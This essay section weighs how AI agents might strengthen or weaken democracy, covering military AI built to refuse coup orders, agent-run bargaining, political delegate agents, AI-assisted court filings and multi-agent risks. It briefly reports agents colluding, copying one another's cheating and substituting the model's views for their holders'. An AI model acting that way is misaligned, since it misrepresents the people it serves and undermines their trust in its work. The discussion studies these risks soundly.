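### Institutions, and machines that refuse

Another reply is that democracy depends more on institutions than on force. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people, but denies that this determines who will be in charge. People and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency to keep their freedom. The essay attributes America's survival to checks and balances, and calls for spreading power over AI widely from the start.

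Ingesson and colleagues provide some support for this. Democracies with conscript armies don't suffer fewer coups than other democracies, which suggests that ordinary soldiers aren't a strong safeguard. Argentina had conscription throughout its coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973. Ingesson and colleagues think officers' attitudes matter more. Replacing privates with machines might therefore remove less protection than Fisher fears, as long as the officers are still people who believe in the constitution.

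But institutions also work through people. A judge's order has an effect because clerks and police officers carry it out, and a ruler could replace them. Fisher therefore wants citizens to reform their institutions before powerful AI arrives, while rulers still need citizens. Fisher also wants legislatures and courts to have their own AI so they can keep up with the executive.

Davidson and colleagues propose building military AI to refuse orders to help with a coup. This could work better than relying on soldiers, who are often frightened, loyal to their commander or angry with the crowd. But mistakes would matter much more, because robots that run on the same model share its faults. When soldiers each decide for themselves, a third of them may refuse, forcing the ruler to back down. The robots will probably all refuse or all obey, and a ruler who controls the training can keep changing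 the model until they obey.

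## Organising many holders, and what agents can do in peacetime

The seventh condition of the armed-citizen argument is that holders can organise. Half a million men with muskets become an army only when somebody tells them where to go, feeds them and gives them a reason to stay. Personal agents could do much of the equivalent organising for a political movement. Unlike guns, they can also deal with officials every day without threatening anyone.

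### Washington's broken staff

Washington told the president of Congress in his *Letter from George Washington to John Hancock (September 25, 1776)* that to depend on militia was "resting upon a broken staff". He complained that men fresh from home were timid and undisciplined, and that so many deserted that other soldiers wanted to leave too. If he had to answer under oath, he wrote, he would say that the militia had done more harm than good. He had reason to exaggerate, since he was asking Congress for a permanent army ten days after the British took New York, but he had also commanded these men for over a year.

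Madison, writing twelve years later, relied on the state governments to supply the missing officers and direction. Those governments had legislatures, courts and taxes before any emergency began. People who share only a brand of personal agent have no such body to lead them, and would have to build one while the ruler watched.

### Why each citizen waits

Washington also described what social scientists now call the collective-action problem. A soldier would listen patiently to a speech about the cause and agree with it, then add that the cause mattered no more to him than to anyone else. Officers said they couldn't ruin their families for a result that would benefit everybody equally.

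Suppose that getting rid of a tyrant would be worth $10,000 to each of a million citizens. If they all march, each faces a 1% chance of a prison term that he would pay $100,000 to avoid, so marching costs him $1,000 on average. Together they would gain $10 billion at a cost of $1 billion. But if each extra marcher raises the chance of success by only one in a million, marching gains him an average of one cent. Each citizen therefore does better to stay at home and hope that the others march.

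Washington's solution was to pay people. He wanted good wages for officers, and a cash bounty, a suit of clothes, a blanket and at least 100 acres of land for each soldier. A movement that can't offer such rewards has to rely on anger, loyalty and a sense of duty, which bring people onto the streets, but usually fewer than the movement needs.

### What agents could do for a march

Agents could help a great deal with people's fear of marching alone. Suppose the police can arrest 10,000 people in a day. If 20,000 people march, each has a 50% chance of arrest, but if a million march, the chance is 1%. Many people would march at 1% but not at 50%, so they wait to see what others do. Their agents could collect private promises to march if at least 500,000 others will, and announce a date only when enough people have promised. They could also find people with similar grievances, draft demands that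 most of them accept, and arrange buses.

A ruler could run 100,000 agents that falsely promise people will march, leaving the real marchers in a half-empty square. The organisers could take a deposit from everyone who promises to come and keep it if they stay at home, but that would require proof of who came, and the police would want that list. A supplier could also refuse to let its agents arrange the march, either by its own choice or on a government's orders.

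An agent can't go to prison in its holder's place, and even with better planning, one person's presence counts for very little. Finding allies may never have been the main obstacle. Social media had already made that much easier, yet on Chenoweth's figures the average movement has been smaller since 2010 than in the 1990s.

### Krier's market of agents

Bargaining is a more promising use, because a deal can pay the people who take part. Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) sets out the most ambitious version. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining were cheap enough.

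Suppose a factory's smoke does $50 of harm a year to each of 10,000 residents, or $500,000 in total, and a filter would cost $300,000 a year. Fitting the filter would produce a net gain of $200,000 a year. But if contacting and negotiating with each resident costs $30, arranging the deal costs $300,000 and nobody does it. If agents can do it for ten cents per resident, it costs $1,000. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a single price for accepting a factory's pollution.

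An obvious difficulty is that one resident may demand a fortune. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which homeowners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that homeowners wouldn't gain by exaggerating, because it might prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway. This seems right for most homeowners, but not for the one with the highest figure. If everyone must agree and receive the same payment, that payment has to cover the highest figure, so that person can gain by raising it. Krier's other remedy, a periodic tax on the price each person claims, is stronger. Someone who values a house at $10 million to block a development would owe tax on $10 million.

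Faster bargaining may also never reach a deal. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes cases with three or more parties in which somebody can always offer a different deal. For example, three neighbours are dividing $300, and any two of them can decide the split. Ann and Bob agree to take $150 each. Carol offers Bob $200 to drop Ann, which would leave Carol with $100. Ann then offers Carol more than that, and so on for ever. Agents would only repeat this cycle faster. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers argue in *Coasean Keep-away* that few parties and easy communication don't guarantee a deal either.

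### A trial of agents as negotiators

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on real bargains. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each person's agent a $100 budget, and left the agents to haggle without further human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned.

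Anthropic also ran three more copies of the market. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. But people rated the deals equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

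These were colleagues trading household items, and the same few dollars' difference may not apply to wages or rents. It is more worrying that the participants didn't notice the difference, because people who are happy with a bad negotiator won't look for a better one. There is also some evidence that agents are too agreeable. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models in a bargaining game negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers.

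Krier proposes vouchers that would give everyone a basic agent, much as the state provides public defenders. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another remedy, certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. That might work between neighbours, but a citizen in a dispute with the tax office can't ask to deal with a weaker agent.

### Agents that speak for people

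*Building Political Superintelligence*, by Andy Hall, proposes giving every citizen an automated delegate for politics. Citizens can't keep track of what their representatives do, and representatives take advantage of this. A delegate could follow council and school board meetings, report decisions that affect its holder, comment on proposed regulations and suggest how to vote. (Hall has consulted for Meta, among others.)

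*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial. In it, 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety, using three methods in random order. They were most satisfied when they argued their own case in a discussion with four AI agents (an average of 7.6 out of 10), less satisfied when an agent interviewed them and then argued for them (6.9), and least satisfied when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone (6.1). Sending an agent may still be a good choice for the hundreds of meetings that people would never attend themselves.

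Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people. Agents had more influence over the budget when they were instructed to write at length or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than four rival models. One person in the human trial felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". If talking more brings more influence, everybody will tell their agents to talk more, and the holders with the most compute will be able to keep their agents talking longest.

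*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people leave their agents alone on a public website of the same name. Agents there join debates on their holders' behalf, drawing on notes from earlier interviews. The site had hosted 140 debates with 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649 respectively. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes about the holder didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

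People could correct anything their agent had written, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. Some of the others were no doubt satisfied, but a legislature that received a million such opinions might be reading mostly the model's views under people's names. Low and colleagues warn that this damage could go unnoticed by the people it affects.

Detailed records don't solve the problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used survey answers from a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors to build 498 agents for each model it tested. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed after discussion. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews a theoretical study with a more hopeful result, in which artificial delegates learned absent voters' habits and voted in their place on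 how to spend public money. The outcomes matched those under full turnout. Voting on familiar choices is probably easier than arguing about new ones.

### Reading budgets and contesting decisions

An agent can be politically useful without speaking for its holder. Schneier, in *How AI Will Change Democracy*, points out that much local government is effectively secret because no journalist attends the meetings. An agent could read every set of minutes and detect when a councillor changes position. Agents could also fill out forms, apply for services and appeal against refusals. Schneier adds that "administrative burdens can be deliberate", so some governments won't welcome this help.

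When agents watch officials, as when they check a lease, the other side's extra compute matters little, because one competent reading of a city budget may be enough to find a suspicious contract. Hall cites research by Snyder and Strömberg, who found that American politicians worked harder where newspapers covered them more closely. But gaps in what agents read can skew their advice. Hall's group found that AI models told left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but very little from newspapers or other parties.

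American courts give the best evidence of what happens when ordinary people get cheap legal help. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. The share of cases in which people represented themselves had long been about 11%, but it reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. It rose in the types of case that depend on formulaic documents, but not in more complex ones. *The New Pro Se* found almost the same increase in about 2.8 million filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove AI caused the rise. That is true, but the pattern is what you would expect if AI had caused it.

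Getting into court is easier than winning. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that complaints that appeared to be AI-generated did no better, and that courts dismissed them more often and earlier. This may be partly because AI encourages people with weak cases to sue.

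Even so, more filings could mean more winners. The Decoder reports 41,490 self-represented filings in fiscal 2025, nearly double the earlier average. If 4% succeed, about 1,660 people win instead of about 830, and judges must handle roughly 20,000 more losing cases.

### When every office gets more letters

British offices have a similar problem. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reports that Newport City Council in Wales is receiving a growing number of AI-assisted comments and complaints. Kommersant (2026), summarising an article in The Guardian, quotes a Labour Party caseworker who says that half the emails her office receives are written with help from AI. Researchers call this "agentic flooding". British tribunals also have record backlogs, and Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, ask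 whether AI is part of the reason.

A long letter of complaint used to show that somebody cared enough to spend an evening writing it. When an agent can write one in seconds, an official can no longer tell a serious grievance from a passing irritation. Schneier expects lawsuits to lose their value as a signal in the same way. People who would have written anyway may suffer most, because their letters now wait in a much longer queue.

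Institutions can use agents too. In June 2026 the British government announced two AI tools to speed up planning applications in England, as Eichler (2026) reports in *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*. A council could use an agent to read every objection carefully, which would serve residents better than skimming them, but it could also use the same agent to write a plausible rejection of each one. Institutions have more files, more money and the power to decide, so they may well gain more from these tools than citizens do. Citizens who previously had no help still gain, since a tenant who never appealed had no chance of winning.

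### When many agents meet

Loyal agents can produce bad results together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way, from conflict, where their goals differ, and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete.

To show miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. American drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and Indian drivers pull over to the left. Although both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating.

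They are less optimistic about conflict, which may get worse as agents improve. An agent that reserves a table at every restaurant in town helps its holder but keeps other people from getting those tables. Agents that constantly move their holders' savings to the best account could start a bank run. In experiments by Piatti and colleagues, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best models of 2024 kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Aligning each agent more closely with its holder wouldn't fix this, because the holders' interests conflict.

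Agents can also cooperate without getting much done. Hall gave a group of agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing of substance. A movement run this way would not threaten anyone. Agents also tend to copy one another's cheating. Given both problems, it seems unwise to assume that a million agents will organise themselves just because each is competent.

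Madison's militia had rules and officers for this purpose. Agents would need something similar, such as the limits Anthis and colleagues suggest on how often each may speak, or shared conventions about who gives way. Somebody has to write and enforce those rules.

### Whether courts, votes and contracts must already work

Most of these uses depend on institutions that already work. An appeal achieves nothing if the judge obeys the ruler, and reporting a stolen budget changes little if nobody can vote the thief out. Krier accepts that this is also true of private bargains. If a delivery company agrees to pay residents so that it can drive down their street and then refuses to pay, a court has to enforce the agreement.

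Bargains with the ruler are harder still, because no court can enforce them against him. Krier takes this problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A ruler can promise not to abuse his power and later break the promise, so people have little reason to accept it. Krier replies that public prices and automatic audits would make theft more embarrassing and corruption easier to detect. That may restrain a politician who faces an election, but a ruler who controls the courts and the newspapers can put up with embarrassment.

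But most governments are only partly lawful, and agents could be very useful under them. A mayor may fear the national auditor, and a minister may obey the courts on pensions while ignoring them on policing. Citizens' agents can look for an official who still has the power and a motive to act, and bring that person a well-prepared case. They can also keep dated records of abuses for a later court. None of this requires threatening violence, so a government has less excuse to respond with soldiers.

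Agents could also help voters notice a military build-up in time to stop it, which is the part of Madison's argument that comes before any fighting. A modern build-up may consist of data centre contracts, surveillance software and small changes to emergency laws, documented across thousands of pages that hardly anyone reads. Agents could read all of these pages every week and tell voters what they find while voting still works, as long as the government keeps publishing them.
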